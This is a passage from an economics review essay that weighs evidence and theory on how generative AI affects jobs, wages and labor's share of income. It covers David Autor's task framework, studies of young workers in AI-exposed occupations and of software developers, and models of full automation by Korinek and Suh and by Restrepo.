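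By 2026, Autor and Thompson were "highly confident" that most adults would still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. They wrote that AI had arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox, and they did not dismiss the possibility that machines would one day exceed all human capacities. They described one scenario with new jobs that nobody can yet imagine, and another in which human labor loses all its scarcity value and most people have nothing to sell. They thought democracy could be in trouble well before that point if labor's share of income fell steeply. As a hedge, they proposed giving every person an ownership stake in productive assets from birth.

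Autor and Thompson are also less sure that AI tools that help workers will keep helping them. In 2024 Autor argued that AI supplements expertise, citing a study in which it made customer-service agents about 14 percent more productive and helped novices most. In 2026 he and Thompson compared customer service to chess, where teams of a person and a computer briefly beat either alone, until the person no longer improved the computer's play. They suggest that customer service may now be following the same path.

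In February 2026 Autor also published "Building pro-worker artificial intelligence," a set of proposals written with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) quotes their definition of pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable." In 2015 Autor argued that automation generally has this effect on the tasks it can't take over. In the 2026 proposals it is a goal that developers and governments could pursue or neglect. It is less clear which outcome he now expects without such efforts. The agenda for his March 2026 lecture, *LAIbor Economics*, covers both sides, with headings that include "We won't be missed" and "Bottlenecks vs. feedback loops."

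Autor still analyzes jobs as bundles of tasks, and still argues that partial automation can raise the value of the remaining tasks and that new work matters. He no longer thinks that tacit knowledge sets a lasting limit on machines. In 2015 he based his reassurance on the kinds of task that machines could not do, but by 2026 he bases it mainly on how long it will take machines to do them.

### Why optimists distrust "this time is different"

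The optimists' best reply is that similar predictions of job losses have been wrong before. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, likes to recall that in 1969 economists expected computers to eliminate all management jobs. Lichtenberg reports that the bank now employs about 20,000 managers. Smith points out that there are about as many translators now as in 2022, though translation looked like an obvious job for AI.

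These failed predictions support different conclusions. Hinton's forecast failed partly because the software was not ready, so its failure is weak evidence about jobs that machines can do. The automation scare of the early 1960s gives the optimists better support, because machines did take over the work and employment still recovered. But people then had plenty of other tasks that no machine could do.

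The other half of the reply is that job losses are easier to foresee than new jobs, which Autor illustrates with an Iowa farmer. Autor repeated the point in 2022, and he and Thompson add Erik Brynjolfsson's example that if the ancient Greeks had automated everything they did, they would still have had no flight, telecommunications or penicillin. Any tally of expected job losses and gains will therefore lean toward losses, even in periods that turn out well for workers.

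That is a good reason to discount such tallies, including those about AI, though it leaves open whether people or machines will do the new work.

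## What employment data since generative AI show

The arguments above are mostly predictions, but since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have been able to check parts of Autor's argument against payrolls, job advertisements and records of people's work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known sign that generative AI is replacing people comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They split occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using scores from Eloundou and her colleagues.

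Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew about 10 percent. The widely quoted 19 percent is the relative gap between them. Employment in the most exposed jobs ended at 89 percent of its starting level, 19 percent below the 110 percent it would have reached if it had kept pace with the other groups. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment in this age group fell only 1.9 percent, and older workers show no comparable gap.

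The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The share of young workers who left or were fired from those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to compare occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the chatbot with those where they mostly work through tasks with it. In occupations where handing over whole tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment was about 10 percent lower for the youngest workers, and the difference shrank with age. Where working through tasks with the chatbot was more common, employment was about 2 percent higher for workers in their forties. This is roughly what Autor's distinction between substitutes and complements predicts, though the evidence is indirect because a language model classified the conversations.

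Base pay hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI. The payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed work, so some changes in pay could have gone unrecorded.

The estimated gap also depends heavily on what the researchers hold constant. This table compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

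| Held constant | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Controlling for education roughly halves the estimate, and it is hard to know whether to do so. If AI is good at what people learn in college, the control removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates' prospects worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, omitting the control attributes their effects to AI.

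Employment in the exposed occupations was also on a different path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 or so are harder to explain as a return to normal, because relative employment kept falling for more than three years after the gain was gone.

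More seriously, the ADP firms may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose data are consistent with no gap. The two sources agree closely within professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed the survey's population weights in 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

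*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, used government records instead of ADP's and found fewer early-career hires in AI-exposed industries. The timing suggested an immediate effect after ChatGPT's release, but Tucker also found some evidence that the trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic. The decline in hiring of young white-collar workers looks real, but its size across the economy and how much of it AI caused are uncertain.

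### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home is the main cause of the decline in junior hiring. A remote junior employee takes more effort to supervise and learns more slowly from colleagues, so firms have less reason to hire one. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Across occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, so a study that measures only one may pick up the effect of the other.

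Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they tested exposure to AI and to remote work separately, each was associated with a fall in the junior share of new hires, of about 5 percentage points by 2025 for an occupation two standard deviations more exposed. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

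A regression with two closely related variables tends to favor the one that is measured better, and exposure scores are a crude measure of AI use. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also found that firms and regions that actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. They claim only that AI doesn't explain most of the shift from junior to senior hiring up to 2025, not that it has had no large effects.

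The timing of the decline supports their argument. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022. When ChatGPT came out, the junior share of new hires in all four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment* reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm from AI exposure.

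Other evidence suggests AI played a role. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks mostly can't work from home but score high on AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among jobs that can't be done remotely, employment of young workers still grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of hires. So the disagreement comes partly from the data, because Lambert and Schindler identify juniors from résumés and the position filled, while the ADP analysis uses age.

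Remote work explains the start of the decline better than its continuation. It spread in 2020 and 2021, but the gap in the ADP data grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Firms could be slow to discover that remote juniors learn less, but the gap's growth as AI improves is easier to explain if AI causes some of it. Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other, because work already organized around documents and messages is easier to automate.

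Interest rates are a third possible explanation. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI diagnosis flawed, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the results in the table above. But the measure of sensitivity relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

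Graduate unemployment has risen, but without a sudden jump that would point to AI as the cause. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. In June it was 5.7 percent for recent graduates and 4.1 percent for all workers, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years. In September 2023, only 3.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, and they are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

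These figures are a good reason not to blame AI for the whole problem. However, they wouldn't show a modest effect on a few occupations, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted as unemployed.

### Bottlenecks in software

Software development is the best test of whether automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to be using AI when the adopter started may have been using it privately.

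The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools in turn: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

| Measure of work | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
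| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180 percent and releases only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks such as review, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. To see what that implies, take a simplified case with one coding stage, one review stage and equal weight on each:

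output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Code, review and output all start at 1, and the amount of review stays the same.

| Amount of code | Output | Value of an extra hour of review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | +21% | 2.2 times as high |
| 2.8 times as much | +24% | 2.4 times as high |
| 10 times as much | +26% | 2.5 times as high |
| Unlimited | +26% | 2.5 times as high |

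More code soon stops helping, and reviewers become much more valuable, which is the second step of Autor's argument. But the last column measures value in units of software, so a reviewer's pay rises that much only if the price of software holds. Demirer and colleagues found weak demand for the extra output. Since mid-2025, new apps have appeared faster in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any.

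The gap between 180 and 30 percent may also overstate the bottleneck. A release with twice as many new features still counts as one release, and many teams publish on a fixed schedule. Some of the extra code may also have had little value, in which case the tools were less productive than the number of commits implies. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure software quality only indirectly and don't cover software that companies build for their own use.

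*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the firm reached its target in ten months.

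A study by He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier work, removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, and put the gain from AI at about 46 percent. Two other methods, designed for staggered adoption, gave only 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent estimate wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think these methods are too conservative because they attribute the company's steep rise in output in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. The true effect is uncertain because the tools weren't assigned at random. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, which makes it a favorable case.

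Review became the constraint, as the O-ring argument would predict. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The company did not respond by having people review more carefully:

- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.
- The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.
- The share on which a human reviewer left a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 percent.

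The firm did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, but this is a crude measure of quality and would miss problems that take years to appear.

Automating code made human review scarcer and therefore more valuable, as Autor's mechanism implies. That gave the company a reason to automate review too, and it automated much of it within months, whereas AT&T took decades to replace its operators.

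Neither study measures employment. At He and colleagues' company, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while output per active developer doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code. Some of the added contributors may have been new hires, and some were probably managers who had rarely written code before. In the ADP data, employment of young workers has declined in some occupations, including software development. Higher output per developer can benefit staff at a growing firm while leaving fewer openings for beginners elsewhere.

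### Radiologists and translators

Radiology and translation are useful for testing the fourth step of Autor's argument, which concerns demand, because software has been good at the central task of each for several years.

American radiologists' pay has risen sharply, and Works in Progress reports that residency programs offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. According to the same article, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one hospital in Vancouver became 27 percent more productive at reading ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more productive at reading CT scans. Imaging per insured American patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Doctors order more scans when results come back quickly, so demand for radiology has probably been elastic.

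Radiology is weak evidence about AI, because people still read the scans. An aging population needs more scans whatever the technology. The number of training places limits the supply of radiologists, so pay rises when demand does. Radiology meets all three of Autor's conditions for workers to gain, but how much AI contributed is unknown.

Translators have fared less well. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Frey, whose 2013 forecast with Michael Osborne was disputed by Autor, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 American local labor markets. Translator employment grew more slowly where Google Translate use rose faster, by about 0.7 percentage points for each one-point rise in use. They estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without this rise. That is compatible with Noah Smith's observation that there are about as many translators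 now as in 2022. The estimate mostly covers older software, not chatbots. Places that adopted Google Translate quickly may also have differed in other ways, although Frey and Llanos-Paredes tried to allow for this.

A count of translators can also miss lost work, because many are freelancers. Official statistics still count a freelancer as a translator if she now corrects machine translations for a lower fee. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. These figures may be too high, because members with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

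People almost certainly read far more translated text than they did twenty years ago, so weak demand for translation can't be the explanation. Most of the additional text involves no translator, while each extra scan usually still goes to a radiologist. Bessen's rule about the elasticity of demand therefore works for radiology but fails for much of translation.

### The economy as a whole

National figures show no sign of mass displacement. American unemployment was 4.1 percent in June 2026. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job, which is less affected by retirement and college attendance than the overall rate, stayed between about 80 and 81 percent from 2023 to 2025, close to its highest level since 2001. In the ADP data, total employment rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4 percent.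 Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 1.1 percent higher in the least exposed.

Employment has held up, but workers' share of income has shrunk, as Autor and Salomons found for earlier technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share at 53.8 percent for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The decline started long before generative AI, so AI can't be its main cause.

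The strongest study that finds no effect comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers' AI use to official records of their earnings and hours, so they could see who used the tools instead of guessing from job titles. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found little effect on earnings or hours, as Lambert and Schindler report. But two years is a short time, and a study of people who have jobs can easily miss people whom firms never hired.

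NPR reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and the data firm Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12 percent in the two years after adoption. Humlum cites this as evidence against the view that AI replaces workers. The evidence is limited because fast-growing firms have both more money to spend on AI and more reason to hire.

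Apollo's Torsten Slok went further, writing on his blog that there was "zero evidence of job losses because of AI", according to Fortune (2026). This is too strong, given the evidence on young workers and translators. Those losses would hardly show in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them held exposed jobs in 2022. An 11 percent fall in those jobs over three and a half years therefore removes at most 0.6 percent of total employment, which ordinary growth easily offsets.

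The statistics can also mislead in the other direction, by missing new jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American records from 1978 to 1998 to explain why job losses show up before job creation, separating firms that already existed in 1978 from those that opened later. If AI creates jobs mainly in new firms, a panel that follows the same firms, like the main ADP sample, would record the losses and miss some of the gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and few have under ten employees.

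The aggregate figures are good evidence that AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work. They don't help much in deciding between Autor and his critics, because nearly all of them expect employment to hold up while automation is partial. About half of American workers were using AI by 2025, but the majority still did most of their work themselves. Low unemployment today is therefore consistent with a forecast of full automation in ten years. The slump in junior hiring also doesn't refute Autor's account of what happens to the tasks that machines leave to people.

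## What happens when machines can do every task

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from economies in which people still do much of the work. Autor assumes that some tasks stay out of machines' reach. General AI, meaning AI that can perform every economically valuable task a person can, with robots where needed, would make that assumption false. Nobody has built it, so economists study it with theoretical models.

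Tasks can complement each other even when people and machines do not, and the results depend on this distinction. In a bakery, kneading complements baking, whoever does the kneading, because more dough is worth little without an oven. If machines can do both tasks, better kneading still makes baking more valuable, but the gain no longer goes to a baker. The O-ring argument therefore holds for workers only while some essential task needs a person.

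### From 99 percent to all of them

Suppose machines can do a share b of all tasks and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks are gross complements. There is one unit of labor and K units of capital, and a unit of either does equally well at any task both can do. Output is then

1 ÷ (b²/K + (1 − b)²)

and the labor share is

(1 − b)² ÷ (b²/K + (1 − b)²)

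Both are special cases of formulas in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). With one unit of labor, the wage equals output times the labor share.

| Tasks machines can do (b) | Capital (K) | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 31 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 99 | 99% | 98 |
| 99% | 100 | 101 | 1% | 1.02 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 5,050 | 50% | 2,550 |
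| 100% | 100 | 101 | 1% | 1 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% | 1 |

As long as some tasks can be done only by people, more capital benefits workers. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, a hundredfold rise in capital lifts the labor share from 55 to 99 percent, because the human tasks become scarce. When machines can do 99 percent, the same rise in capital raises the wage from about 1 to 2,550. This is the most favorable case for the second step of Autor's argument.

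When machines can do every task, extra capital doesn't raise the wage. People work alongside the machines and add one unit to the machines' total of K, so labor's exact share is 1/(K + 1), which is tiny but not zero. The formula gives a labor share of zero when b is 1 because it assumes that people work only on tasks that machines can't do.

The elasticity between tasks is 0.5 in every row, and most estimates of it are below 1. An elasticity below 1 guarantees that workers gain from more and better machines only while b is also below 1. Once machines can do every task, a person and a machine are perfect substitutes in each one, even if the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

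Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. With 100 units of capital and 99 percent of tasks automated, the whole workforce crowds into the remaining 1 percent. Each human task then gets about as much labor as each machine task gets capital, so people are no longer scarce and earn almost exactly what a unit of capital earns.

### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh study how an economy might move through these cases over time. They split work into tasks much smaller than those in the O\*NET database. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and reading the expression on a student's face. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing resources a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises steadily.

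If the amount of capital stays fixed, wages first rise with automation and then fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labor and the elasticity is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. They rise at first because automation puts plentiful machines to use and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and they fall once there are too many people for the tasks that are left.

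Investment pushes wages back up, because more capital makes people scarce again. The long-run result depends on whether capital grows faster than the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run, and their formulas give these outcomes:

| Yearly shrinkage in the share of tasks left to people | Wage growth | Output growth | Labor share |
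|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | Settles above zero |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | Settles above zero |
| 10% | 16% | 18% | Tends to zero |
| 15% | 6% | 18% | Tends to zero |
| 20% | None, after a collapse | 18% | Tends to zero |

The top row resembles the past century in rich countries. The 18 percent figure comes from the assumed productivity of capital and is not a forecast. In the third and fourth rows, wages grow forever but more slowly than output, so the labor share must shrink toward zero. Korinek and Suh's proposition puts the labor share at one in these cases, but this conflicts with their formulas and looks like a mistake.

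All five rows assume that some tasks always remain too complex for machines. Korinek and Suh also consider a case where human tasks have a maximum complexity, which they find plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. The threshold then eventually passes the hardest human task, and however much people save, wages collapse until a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. In their simulations the wage starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds.

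They simulate full automation in twenty years and in five, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In both cases wages collapse before automation is complete, and in the faster one they do so after about three years. Another simulation combines a burst of automation with a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse there too but recover from about the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that labor had permanently lost its value.

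The assumption of unlimited task complexity is hard to believe as a claim about human ability, since a finite brain can't do infinitely complex tasks. Korinek and Suh also suggest reading it as a claim about choice, which is easier to believe because society might always reserve some tasks for people.

Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions have opposite effects on wages. In the first, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals or energy, so capital can't grow forever and labor eventually loses its scarcity value, even if some tasks always require people. If a tenth of income goes to the fixed resource, wages in an otherwise ordinary economy peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after about twenty-five. In the second, AI also speeds up research, which makes everything more productive, including labor, and wages can grow rapidly after a collapse.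 Korinek and Suh expect both effects but don't combine them in one model.

### Wages tied to the cost of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes that general AI will arrive. Pascual Restrepo, who developed the displacement and reinstatement framework with Acemoglu, has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. In his model, AI can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. It therefore becomes possible to automate every task, though not necessarily worthwhile.

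Restrepo divides work into two kinds. As output keeps growing, either the amount of *bottleneck* work keeps rising or its value becomes unlimited. His examples include producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. *Supplementary* work can stay fixed in quantity, at a bounded price, while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples.

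His main result is that the economy automates all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so any bottleneck work done only by people would hold back everything else. At some point it becomes worthwhile to use compute for that work.

This seems to contradict David Ricardo's nineteenth-century principle of comparative advantage. A country gains from trade by specializing in what it does relatively best, even if its partner is better at everything. By analogy, people should end up with some essential work to themselves. Restrepo replies that the principle never required both partners to specialize. When one country is very large, it makes both goods and its costs determine their prices, because the small country can't supply enough of either. In the same way, people still work, but they do so alongside machines,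 whose costs determine people's wages.

Once compute does all the bottleneck work, output is a sum. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, it is

A × (compute + the compute needed to replicate the workforce)

and a worker's wage is A times the compute needed to replicate that worker, where A is what one unit of compute adds to output.

Suppose a unit of compute earns $3 an hour and ten units can replace any worker, so each worker earns $30 an hour. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute, labor gets half of all income. With 9,000 units it gets 10 percent, and with 99,000 units it gets 1 percent. The wage stays at $30 throughout, whereas under partial automation the extra compute would have made each worker more valuable.

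Supplementary jobs survive because the people who do them earn less than the compute to replace them would cost. Otherwise, firms would automate the work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presented this as a prediction that most jobs will survive, but Restrepo himself only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

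Lichtenberg also misreports the numbers behind the falling labor share. He puts the computing power of all human brains combined at 10¹⁸ operations per second, but in Restrepo's paper that is the upper estimate for a single brain, and the lower one is 10¹⁶. Eight billion brains would therefore perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations per second, while Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. On this rough count, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold, or more than sixteen doublings, to match humanity. Restrepo cites a highly speculative estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, but the labor share would be negligible long before then.

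What happens to workers' pay on the way to this outcome depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, firms automate tasks gradually as they can afford to, and total wages rise along the way. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can cause a sudden drop in somebody's pay. Pay for a skill falls to the compute-based wage when AI masters the last task that only people with that skill could do. Gans and Goldfarb's office worker faces the same sudden drop, but in a single job rather than a whole skill.

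Restrepo's claim that wages separate from growth also needs qualifying. In his own paper, when AI does scientific research, knowledge multiplies the output of both compute and workers. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and β, the rate at which new ideas become harder to find, were 2, knowledge would grow by 10 percent a year, output by 30 percent, and production workers' wages by 10 percent. The labor share would still tend to zero, but wages would double about every seven years.

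### Would the average worker be better off?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from general AI. If the average wage fell from $100 a day to $80, a representative group of workers could leave and produce $100 a day each without the new machines, as before. The rest of the economy would lose only the $80 a day that each of them had been adding, so total output would rise. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the average wage can't have fallen below $100.

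The argument is valid, but it covers only the average, and a particular worker may still lose a great deal. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A group that left the AI economy would have to compete with it for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this and answers that AI would help expand the supply of such resources. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. This offers less reassurance to workers who rent than to those who own land.

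In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) comment formally on the paper and raise a more damaging problem. Neil Thompson, the first author, worked with Autor on the theory of expertise. Restrepo compares general AI with an economy that has no compute at all. But machines already do many tasks today, and Thompson and his co-authors consider it unclear whether workers would gain from the move from today's economy to general AI.

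With the values Korinek and Suh use in their model, the wage is 0.5 when machines can do nothing, about 1.4 at today's level of automation and 0.5 when machines can do everything. Full automation would therefore leave workers no worse off than in a world without machines, as Restrepo argues, but nearly two-thirds worse off than they are now. A group that left the AI economy with today's technology would escape this loss only if it owned its machines. Otherwise it would have to rent them for about three times today's price, because their owners could get that much in the AI economy. Overall productivity would have to rise 2.8-fold to bring the wage back to 1.4. Faster research could achieve that, so the loss need not be permanent.

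Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that workers are paid what they add to output. If the owners of AI systems become rich enough to dominate politics, they may change how the economy divides its income. Restrepo's guarantee of higher average pay depends on competitive markets, so it doesn't cover this case. His argument that labor's share of income will fall is much stronger than his argument that pay will rise, because it requires only that compute keep growing relative to the number of people.

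### Who does the new tasks

The British economist Daniel Susskind accepts the usual reply to worries about automation, which is that growth creates new work. In *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Susskind (2026) starts from the same two effects as Autor, substitution and complementarity, but argues that complementarity helps people only if they are the best choice for the additional tasks. In a TED talk that the blog Angry Bear reproduced, he grants that technological progress increases the total amount of work, but says it is wrong to think that "necessarily, human beings will be best placed to perform those tasks."

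He calls this mistake the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy," according to the human-resources magazine HRM Online, which also quotes his example of satellite navigation. Navigation makes a human driver better at the job, but once software drives the car, it makes the software better at driving instead and no longer complements a person.

One reason to take this seriously is Korinek and Suh's argument that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new task in 2022, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that could already do each part could do the new job as soon as it was invented. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect relies on humans having an advantage in new tasks, and with general AI there is no obvious reason to expect that advantage. If Susskind's objection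 is right, new tasks may still go to people, but this isn't guaranteed.

Complementarity between tasks may even speed up the replacement of people. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines learn each task from data produced by doing it. When tasks are strong complements, the economy can't neglect the ones machines do badly, so people keep doing them in quantity. Their work produces the data that machines need to learn those tasks, so labor, in the paper's words, "trains its own replacement." Wages rise at first, then stagnate as automation becomes complete.

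If tasks substitute for one another easily and extra data soon stops helping much, capital can instead concentrate on the tasks with plenty of data, while the others stay human and wages keep growing. This exception disappears when lessons from one task help machines with others, because automation then becomes complete however easily tasks substitute. A worker who does a bottleneck task would therefore gain while machines' abilities stayed fixed and lose once machines began to learn from the work.

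This is a theoretical result, and Farboodi and colleagues don't estimate how fast it would happen. They find that the last stages are slow if the amount of capital is fixed, because people keep doing a long tail of tasks for which compute is too expensive. The software firm that doubled its coding output and then automated much of its code review is consistent with the early part of their story, though review may have been easy to automate anyway.

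### The comparison with horses

Economists who expect machines to replace people in production often compare workers to horses, as Wassily Leontief did in the early 1980s. In the nineteenth century, railways created more work for horses, because passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station. Then trucks and tractors took over the short trips and the farm work. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960.

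Engines complemented horses for decades, until a machine could do the tasks horses still did. A forecaster who relied on the record up to 1900 would have concluded that engines were good for horses. Autor mentions the blacksmiths and stable hands who lost their trade to the car, but they could move to other work, whereas horses could do little else.

The case also shows how Restrepo's argument about a separate territory can fail. Horses could still pull plows as well as before, but they needed land for their feed, and a farmer with a tractor could use that land to grow crops for sale. Once the feed was worth more than the plowing, keeping the horse lost money. People also need land and energy to live, so their wages could in principle fall below the cost of living even if they were as productive as before.

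The comparison between workers and horses is weaker in other respects. People can learn many kinds of work, including kinds that did not exist when they were young. They own land, houses and shares, so they can receive income from the machines that replace them. They also vote and buy goods and services, and some will pay extra to deal with another person. Most horses left in America today serve people who want a horse for riding or sport, rather than just a means of transport.

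### What could keep people complementary

Susskind himself doesn't expect paid work to vanish completely. In *What will remain for people to do*, he identifies three limits that would leave tasks for people even if machines were better at all of them: comparative advantage, buyers' preference for a human provider, and the moral judgment that some decisions may require. Physical work may also be left to people. These reasons for work to remain differ in how long they are likely to last and in whether they would raise pay or only preserve jobs.

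As long as compute is scarce, it makes economic sense to use people for the tasks where they save the most of it. Compute could stay scarce for a long time. Thompson and colleagues point out that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent by 2015–2018. They also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that human labor would remain cheaper for decades in many of them even if the technology's cost halved every year.

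Those figures describe general-purpose processors and one kind of AI. Better algorithms have more than made up for slower progress in chips. Thompson and colleagues report that from 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to 22,000 times more compute, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold improvement. Costly compute is therefore a good reason to expect a slow transition. But people who keep their jobs because compute is costly are substitutes for machines, so better machines would not make them more valuable, and their pay is limited to the cost of the compute they save.

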